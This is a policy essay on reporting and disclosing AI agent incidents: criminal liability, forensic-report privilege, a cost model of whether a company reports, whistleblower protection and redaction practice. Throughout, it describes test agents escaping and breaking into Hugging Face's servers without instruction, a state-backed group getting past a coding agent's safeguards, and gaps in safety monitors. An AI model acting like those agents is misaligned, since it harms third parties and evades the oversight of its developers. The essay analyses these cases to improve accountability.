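The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. When a person breaks into a server, the intention is usually obvious. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. On that account, no human intended to access those systems, though OpenAI did intend to run a hacking test.

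A prosecutor could argue that a company which orders agents to hack, and knows that some have already escaped, intends what follows. But knowingly accepting a risk is normally recklessness, not intent, and the Act punishes reckless damage only when it results from intentional access. Victims who sue under the Act face the same obstacle. They could sue for negligence instead, though courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in those cases.

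This uncertainty discourages frankness. An engineer's note that "agents were getting out and we carried on" would be among the most useful sentences in a postmortem, but a cautious lawyer would want to remove it because it would also be a prosecutor's best evidence of intent. Bonta's two claims avoid this problem because neither requires proof that OpenAI meant to enter anyone's computer.

### When courts order companies to hand over their forensic reports

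Companies often try to keep an investigation confidential by having their lawyers commission it. US law protects confidential legal advice and, separately, documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide an agent's transcripts by sending them to a lawyer, but it may be able to withhold the lawyer's analysis of them.

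Capital One tried to claim this protection for a report on a 2019 breach, in which a hacker took data on about 106 million of its customers and applicants. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant for responding to incidents. After the breach, its law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work. Mandiant's report went first to the lawyers, then to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

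In 2021 another federal court ruled similarly against Clark Hill, a law firm that hackers had attacked. The firm said it had run one investigation for business reasons and another for its lawyers, but the court found that only the second had produced a proper report. The firm had also shared that report with the FBI. The retailer Target had succeeded with the same argument in 2015 because it really had run two investigations.

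Companies have responded by writing less down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed dozens of lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to recommend improvements, limited who could read the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report. A company that follows this advice may protect itself in court but leave its engineers unsure what to fix.

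The Capital One ruling makes it risky for AI developers to share an incident report widely. A report that goes to engineers, a government office and an outside evaluator such as METR looks like an ordinary business document. Staff could keep a separate legal analysis, as Target did, but the sequence of events and the failed safeguards would still belong in the shared report.

### A simple model of the decision to report

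Suppose a company has found an incident that nobody else knows about. Let *L* be what disclosure would cost it in lawsuits, penalties and lost business, and *s* the share of that cost that legal protection removes. Let *q* be the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and *F* the extra penalty for having failed to report it. A company that cares only about money will report when

(1 − s)L < q(L + F).

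The left side is the cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of silence. With illustrative values of L = $50 million, q = 0.3 and F = $1 million, and no protection, reporting costs $50 million, while silence costs 0.3 × $51 million, or $15.3 million on average, so the company stays silent.

A loss of $50 million is a reasonable assumption for a serious case, given that Capital One settled its customers' claims for $190 million. The table shows what happens when the other values change.

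| Case, with L = $50m | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $50m | $15.3m | Silence |
| Penalty rises to $120m | $50m | $51m | Reporting |
| Chance of discovery doubles to 0.6 | $50m | $30.6m | Silence |
| Law removes 70% of the cost | $15m | $15.3m | Reporting |
| Law removes 40%, and chance of discovery is 0.6 | $30m | $30.6m | Reporting |
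| Penalty is $500m, and chance of discovery is only 0.1 | $50m | $55m | Reporting |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to change the decision in the starting case, where it would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery exceeded 98%. At a 30% chance, the penalty makes reporting worthwhile only if disclosure would cost less than about $430,000, so it encourages companies to report minor incidents but not serious ones. The last row uses a penalty roughly as large as the EU could impose on Anthropic, which would make reporting cheaper than staying silent even when discovery is unlikely.

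For most of the 2026 incidents, no US law clearly required a report, so the penalty F was zero. Without a penalty, protection would have to remove more than 70% of the cost to persuade the company in the example to report.

The model leaves out the cost of a cover-up. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, while a federal regulator was investigating an earlier breach. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstruction. If concealment tripled L in the example, silence would cost $45.3 million on average, nearly as much as reporting. Individual managers who could face prosecution may weigh the risk very differently from their company.

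The model also treats disclosure as a single act with a fixed cost. A private warning to a server's owner probably creates less legal risk than a published postmortem, and may reduce the eventual damages if the owner can change its passwords in time. The probability of discovery, q, isn't fixed either, because victims improve their monitoring, competitors search their own logs and employees talk. Irregular's tests affected several developers, so each had reason to expect that another's disclosure would expose its own case.

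The model covers only companies that already know about the incident, which is its most serious limitation. Higher penalties for concealment could make companies less willing to search their transcripts for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring.

### Protections that other reporting systems offer

Protections differ in which legal risks of reporting they remove. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System mainly protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics from the regulator. NASA removes names from reports before publishing them. If the regulator learns of a violation from another source, it will usually still waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the person filed a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. These conditions exclude deliberate and repeat offenders, whom blanket immunity would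 protect.

Federal law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a plane crash in a lawsuit for damages. This lets the board state a probable cause without deciding who pays. Victims' families can still sue, and courts let them use investigators' factual reports, but they need their own experts to prove the cause.

The critical-infrastructure law CIRCIA protects companies that report cyber incidents. Nobody can sue a company for filing a required report or use the report as evidence, and regulators generally can't use it to take action against the company. Plaintiffs can still obtain logs and other records that exist independently of the report. The reporting duties are not yet in force, and they apply to the organisations that are attacked.

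The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, such as network addresses and exploited flaws. A developer could probably rely on it when sending those details to other companies. The Act would be less useful for sharing an account of why an agent misbehaved, because it doesn't describe that sort of information.

The Act's future is also uncertain. The South Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) says the Act lapsed for a time in 2025 and now runs until 11 December 2026. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also gives December as the expiry date. Another press account says the protections lapse in January, but December fits better with officials' discussion of an approaching deadline. Short extensions also do harm. The *2025 Annual Report on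 Implementation* (2026) from CSC 2.0, a project that tracks US cybersecurity reforms, finds that weaker liability protections have strained trust between the government and infrastructure operators.

| Protection | Who benefits | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting system | Individual aviation workers | The regulator's use of the report, and often the penalty | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations |
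| Bar on accident-board reports | Anyone sued over a crash | The board's report, including its finding of cause | Factual reports, physical evidence, witnesses |
| CIRCIA | Organisations reporting to CISA | Lawsuits over the filing, and use of the report as evidence | The underlying facts and records |
| 2015 information-sharing Act | Companies sharing technical threat data | Lawsuits over the sharing | Lawsuits over the incident |
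| EU Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models | Treating the act of reporting as an admission | Use of the facts reported |

The EU's protection is the weakest. A report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a regulator can't treat the filing itself as proof of guilt. But anyone can still use the facts in the report, such as an alert that staff ignored, against the company.

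Developers that share information about software flaws face similar questions. A US programme called Gold Eagle brings agencies, AI developers and infrastructure companies together to repair flaws that AI has discovered. The law firm Wiley's alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies should consider before they volunteer.

### Whom would the White House's proposal protect?

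In October the Super Intelligence Force warned AI developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. In November it proposed a reward for reporting instead, and accounts differ on who would receive it.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's blog post, describes at least 12 months of relief for AI companies that report critical incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the summary, companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted to protect infrastructure operators from punitive regulatory action.

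The second account is more convincing. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a discussion of how infrastructure providers could share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the same meeting also covered standards for AI developers, which may be why the two subjects were confused.

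The proposal is therefore mainly for companies that are attacked, including AI developers. It is less clear whether a developer could also claim relief after its own agent attacks someone. The reported wording, "incidents" that a company reports voluntarily, is broad enough to include that case, but none of the better accounts suggests that the task force had it in mind.

A presidential memo dated 7 December takes the idea further but doesn't resolve this point. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that agencies have a year to encourage voluntary reporting and propose ways to reduce the liability it can create. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies would still have to fix the flaws they report. The 12 months is the agencies' deadline, whereas in the November proposal it was the minimum length of the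 relief.

The memo could matter a great deal to developers if agencies decide it covers them. But federal agencies can relax only their own enforcement and can't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing, so neither the proposal nor the memo would have prevented California's lawsuit. In the model, a promise of regulatory leniency may remove only a small part of L.

### The case against protection

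Protecting companies that report incidents can shift costs to their victims. Suppose the $50 million in the example is all compensation owed to a hospital whose systems an agent damaged. If the law cut that compensation by 70% in return for a report, the hospital would have to absorb $35 million, even though it did nothing wrong. A prompt warning may be worth much less to the hospital than the money.

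The comparison changes if the company would otherwise have hidden the incident. The hospital would then have had a 30% chance of recovering $50 million, worth $15 million on average. With the protection, the hospital receives $15 million for certain and also gets the warning. The company's expected cost barely changes, from $15.3 million to $15 million, so its incentive to prevent incidents is about the same.

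This result depends on a low chance that the incident would be discovered anyway. Hugging Face had detected the July intrusion and had the name of an OpenAI server before OpenAI made contact, so protection would have greatly reduced OpenAI's liability in return for news that was already coming out. Protection should therefore go only to companies that report an incident before a victim, journalist or investigator is likely to expose it. The US Justice Department already applies a similar condition when companies report their own crimes.

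Immunity could also reward carelessness. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty environments, not from models outsmarting the people running the tests, and that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. If that is right, a broad safe harbour would excuse companies for skipping ordinary precautions. Irregular's accidental internet access seems a fair example, but the description fits OpenAI's case less well because its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw. Thallam suggests that Congress set up an incident-reporting system.

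Raising F, the penalty for concealment, would avoid most of these objections. If it were $120 million, the company in the example would report, the hospital could claim its full $50 million, and the company would have more reason to prevent the next incident. But a small deployer couldn't pay such a penalty, and legislators have so far preferred much smaller ones.

A narrower protection, like CIRCIA's, covers only the report itself. Plaintiffs could still obtain the agent's transcripts and question the engineers, but they couldn't quote the company's own analysis of its mistakes. That would remove a modest share of L, so it would probably need to be combined with a substantial penalty for failing to report. This protection would suit the full account that a developer writes for other engineers. A short notice to an affected party needs less protection because it can leave out causes and fault.

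*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting, liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers as separate gaps in the regulation of AI. Treating them separately makes sense because a government can require reports and protect the people who make them without cancelling victims' claims.

### Employees who report when the company does not

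Protecting whistleblowers raises q, the chance that an incident comes out. In the example, if q doubles to 0.6, the share of costs that the law must remove falls from about 69% to 39%. Whistleblower protection also helps in cases where managers have decided not to search the logs, or not to tell anyone what a search found.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

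An engineer who found the visa forms in a transcript might have had no protection under this law, because 20 incomplete applications are much less serious than a catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees, but they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a law. That is hard to show when no law clearly requires the company to report. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect staff who report AI security flaws or a failure to respond to substantial dangers, even if the company's conduct was legal.

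The EU's whistleblower directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a broader group of people, including contractors and former workers. This matters for agent incidents because outside evaluators ran or designed several of the tests that went wrong. But like California's general law, the directive protects reports of illegal conduct.

Private agreements can silence people whom the law would protect. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Current and former OpenAI staff have since warned publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, and the California complaint quotes their warning.

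Whistleblower protections usually cover employees only when they report to a manager or a government office. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't list affected parties, so an engineer who emailed Hugging Face to warn it about the agents in its servers could not have relied on that protection.

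## How much can be published without helping attackers?

An account of how an agent broke into a server can help engineers prevent the next break-in, but it can also help criminals carry one out. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to leave out some details when they publish a report. They also have competitors, lawsuits and their reputation to consider, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these concerns explains a particular omission.

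### What a report can give away

The most urgent danger is that a report reveals an unfixed software flaw. If one organisation has set up a server badly, the danger ends when it corrects the mistake. A flaw in a widely used product is dangerous for longer, because everyone who runs it has to install the fix. In 2017 hackers took data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which the software's maker had released a fix two months earlier.

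A report can also teach a method, such as a way around a model's safeguards. The same method may work on several developers' models, so no single company can stop it. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model also keeps the old version, even if its developer later changes the model. A public account can usually describe the effect and the warning signs without giving the method's wording or steps.

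Disclosing that a capability exists can't be undone. After the Hugging Face breach, people knew that hundreds of agents could organise an attack that nobody had ordered. That may have encouraged some criminals, but defenders needed to know it too, and silence would have kept it from criminals only until another developer's agents did something similar. A developer might justify a short delay while it warns the most exposed organisations, but not permanent secrecy.

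Weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, such as a type of action that its monitors tend to miss, are also sensitive. A customer who wants to misuse the model could exploit the gap. In principle, a later model could too, because developers train models on text from the web. But the developer can fix its own monitors, so if it still can't publish the details a year later, it may not have fixed them.

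### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers argued for decades about what to do with unrepaired software flaws, and most now follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The finder tells the software's maker privately, gives it a fixed period to repair the flaw, and then publishes. Without a deadline, a maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to repair it quickly. CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports between finders and makers, normally allows 45 days.

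The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives software makers to repair a flaw. The team looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and has changed its rules several times. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that it first made the deadline automatic, removing some discretion that individual researchers had. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that it later added 30 days for users to install a repair before the technical details come out. If the maker misses the 90-day deadline, the team publishes the details anyway. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

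In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, explains that a repair often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer ships the fix. Each announcement gives the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, so that companies further along the chain know to ask. The trial was still running in November 2026, when the team's public list, *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025), included flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

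An AI developer could use the same format after an incident. It could announce that its agent had entered another company's server through a flaw in a product, say that it had told the product's maker about the flaw, and give a date for publishing the details. The public would learn of the incident within days but would not get instructions for repeating it.

Willis calls the early announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because an attacker can now set many agents to search a named product for the flaw. Naming an operating system narrows the search very little, but naming a small program might narrow it enough for the agents to find the flaw. For small products, the developer should probably leave out the name until a fix is available.

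The finder may also have mixed motives. One objection in the discussion of *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, is that Google benefits from reducing confidence in competitors' products, although half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own. AI developers have the same conflict of interest when an agent finds a flaw in a rival's software. A fixed disclosure period that applies to everyone, including the finder, leaves less room for favouritism.

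### Does publication speed up repairs or attacks?

Publishing a software flaw can help attackers, but it also appears to speed repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Project Zero's figures are consistent with this. Makers took an average of about 80 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021, though they may have become faster for other reasons too.

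*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to measure how disclosure affects attacks. It identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The sample is small and includes only flaws that attackers already knew about. Still, it suggests that secrecy stops the many attackers who copy disclosed flaws but does little to stop the few who find flaws themselves.

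AI agents weaken that protection. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the official public description, and 7% when it didn't. Withholding the description worked very well against a model of that generation. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents needed no description to find and use a flaw that nobody had reported.

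Users also have less time to install patches before attacks begin. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. A patch itself gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, so the 30 days that Project Zero adds for installation may protect users less than they used to.

The 90-day wait before publication works only if nobody else finds the flaw in that time. Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017) estimated that somebody else finds 15 to 20% of flaws within a year, while Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) estimated about 6%. At a steady 15% a year, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days is about 4%. As an illustration, if agents made second discoveries ten times as frequent, that chance would rise to about 33%, and the maker would have to fix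 the flaw within nine days to bring it back to 4%. When an agent found the flaw, a second discovery may be especially likely, because thousands of copies of the same model may be working on similar tasks.

That is an argument for shorter periods, but makers have to be able to meet them. AI can help by writing repairs. In the final of a US defence research contest in August 2025, AI systems took 45 minutes on average to submit one. Somebody still has to check each repair and get it to users, and volunteer projects are already struggling with the volume of reports. curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reporting flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. A developer whose agent finds a flaw should therefore send a tested repair with the report whenever it can.

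Ninety days is still a reasonable upper limit for a flaw that an agent found in a sealed test and never used outside it. Once an agent has used the flaw on somebody else's system, the seven-day rule for active attacks is a better model. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left files on another company's service, and a developer can't be sure who else has read such files. Users should at least have a repair or advice on protecting themselves by the seventh day. The technical details can wait for the usual 90 days, or until 30 days after a repair.

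### Who tells the software maker?

In the best-documented case, the agents' developer, OpenAI, told the maker of its internal server's software about the flaw a day after discovering that agents had taken over the server. It appears to have done so voluntarily, since the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts its reporting duty on the maker of a product, and no general US law requires someone who finds a flaw to report it. OpenAI's June 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software leaves the publication date open by default.

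When an agent uses an unknown software flaw to enter a stranger's server, both the agent's developer and the server's owner could tell the software's maker, and each might assume that the other had done so. The duty should fall on the developer, because it has the transcripts. The developer should tell the maker within 24 hours of recognising the flaw, and tell the server's owner that it has done so. If the developer can't work out whose software it was, it can report the flaw to CERT/CC or a national cyber agency.

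A small business that deploys an agent won't usually recognise a new flaw. It could send the log to the model's developer, which would then have the same 24 hours to report any flaw. An evaluator that designs and runs tests has the expertise to report flaws directly, and its contracts with developers should not be able to prevent that.

### Graded release

A developer doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. Security teams label what they share with the *Traffic Light Protocol*, which FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains:

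- **Red** information is only for the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting.
- **Amber** information can go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- **Green** information can circulate within a community, such as the security teams of AI developers.
- **Clear** information has no limits. NIST, NSA and CISA gave their October guidance on agent incidents this label.

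The labels are easy to use, but they rely on trust. A recipient who ignores one has not necessarily broken any law, and the labels do not expire automatically. Organisations that handle a lot of secrets often use more levels. METR (2026) describes six for the information it holds about AI developers and others, from public to "internally siloed".

A developer can publish the main report and put the sensitive details in a *confidential annex*, a separate document for a regulator or other authority. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When the annex comes out years later, readers can use the code to check that nobody has rewritten it.

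Another option is to let independent reviewers read everything and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. A company that an agent has attacked might ask better questions than a professional auditor.

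Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy a safety practice and test whether it works for them, scientists with no stake in the industry could contribute, and everyone could judge how good the reviewer was. She adds that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Redactions meant to stop rivals from catching up may therefore also make it harder for them to improve their safety.

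### A test for withholding

Arnold and Llerena accept that publishing dangerous information is a real worry, but so is losing public scrutiny of safety failures. Security has also served as a cover for embarrassment. In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia, and three of the victims' widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying that the aircraft had been carrying secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without reading the report. In 2000 one victim's daughter obtained a declassified copy, which contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about secret equipment. A federal appeals court nevertheless rejected the families' claim of fraud in 2005, reasoning that information about how the aircraft worked might have been sensitive at the time.

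President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred US officials from using secrecy to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. It also required them to record who had classified a document, why, and when the secrecy would end.

AI developers should meet a similar standard, with the addition of somebody from outside. For each important omission, a company should name three things:

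- **The harm:** who could do what with the information. "Security reasons" is too vague.
- **The reviewer:** an outsider who has seen the information and is free to disagree in public about whether it needs to stay secret.
- **The expiry date:** a date, or an event such as a repair, after which the company will publish.

Withholding details of an unrepaired flaw is easy to justify. Attackers could use the flaw to enter other servers, the software's maker or a cyber agency can confirm that, and the secrecy ends once the flaw is repaired. This justification would not cover withholding the reasons OpenAI's on-call staff had for letting a test continue on 27 June, because attackers could do nothing with them. OpenAI may have left them out for legal reasons, but if so, it should say that.

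### The 2025 espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the attackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

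Security specialists complained that Anthropic's report contained no *indicators of compromise*, which reports on hacking groups usually include. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that companies use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report gave defenders nothing they could act on. Others pointed out that they could not check Anthropic's claims about who was responsible or how much the AI had done. Within a day, Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It had meant thousands in total, often several per second.

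Anthropic's choice of what to publish was odd, because it described in general terms how the group had organised its agents and got past the model's safeguards, which might interest imitators, but left out the traces, which mostly help defenders. Publishing the traces could have shown the attackers what Anthropic was able to see, but they already knew it had found them, because it had closed their accounts.

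There are better arguments for omitting the traces. The group relied largely on ordinary hacking tools that security products already detect, so the traces might have added little, and some could have identified victims. Anthropic may also have shared them privately. But its public report named no specific harm, no outsider who had agreed with the omission, and no date for releasing more. Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism with one sentence stating that a national cyber agency held the traces and would pass them to companies at risk.

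### The redactions in METR's assessment

Anthropic had the same right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as OpenAI had in the Hugging Face investigation, although the assessment isn't about an incident. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

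The harm Anthropic named to METR was that the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers", not that it could help attackers. This may be a sincere safety concern, since a faster race could be dangerous and Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down. But a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors for commercial reasons. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company's head of UK and Ireland to a House of Commons committee, gives both reasons in one sentence.

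METR saw the evidence but did not necessarily agree with the redactions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". In an earlier review of another Anthropic report, METR (2025) received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts and commented on the redactions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence, so that review can't serve as the outside check on that decision.

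Much less secrecy is sometimes possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' wishes. It states that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted. That risk is closer to the subject of an incident report than the pace of research is.

The UK committee asked Anthropic for the full assessment in November. White refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. He is right as far as the stated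 harm goes, because competitors would gain nothing unless the committee leaked the document. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read it on its premises without taking copies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He still wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

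Anthropic has not given an expiry date for its redactions, although details of how a company trained its models in October 2026 should be much less useful to competitors after a year or two of new releases. Anthropic could promise to review each redaction after 12 months and publish whatever no longer gives competitors an advantage.

In the same work, METR also found an omission that is harder to justify on competitive grounds. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but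 found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing the private sentence would have shown the public how unsure Anthropic was while teaching competitors almost nothing about how to train a model. A company can have good reasons to remove evidence from a public report, but the public version should express the same degree of confidence as the private one.
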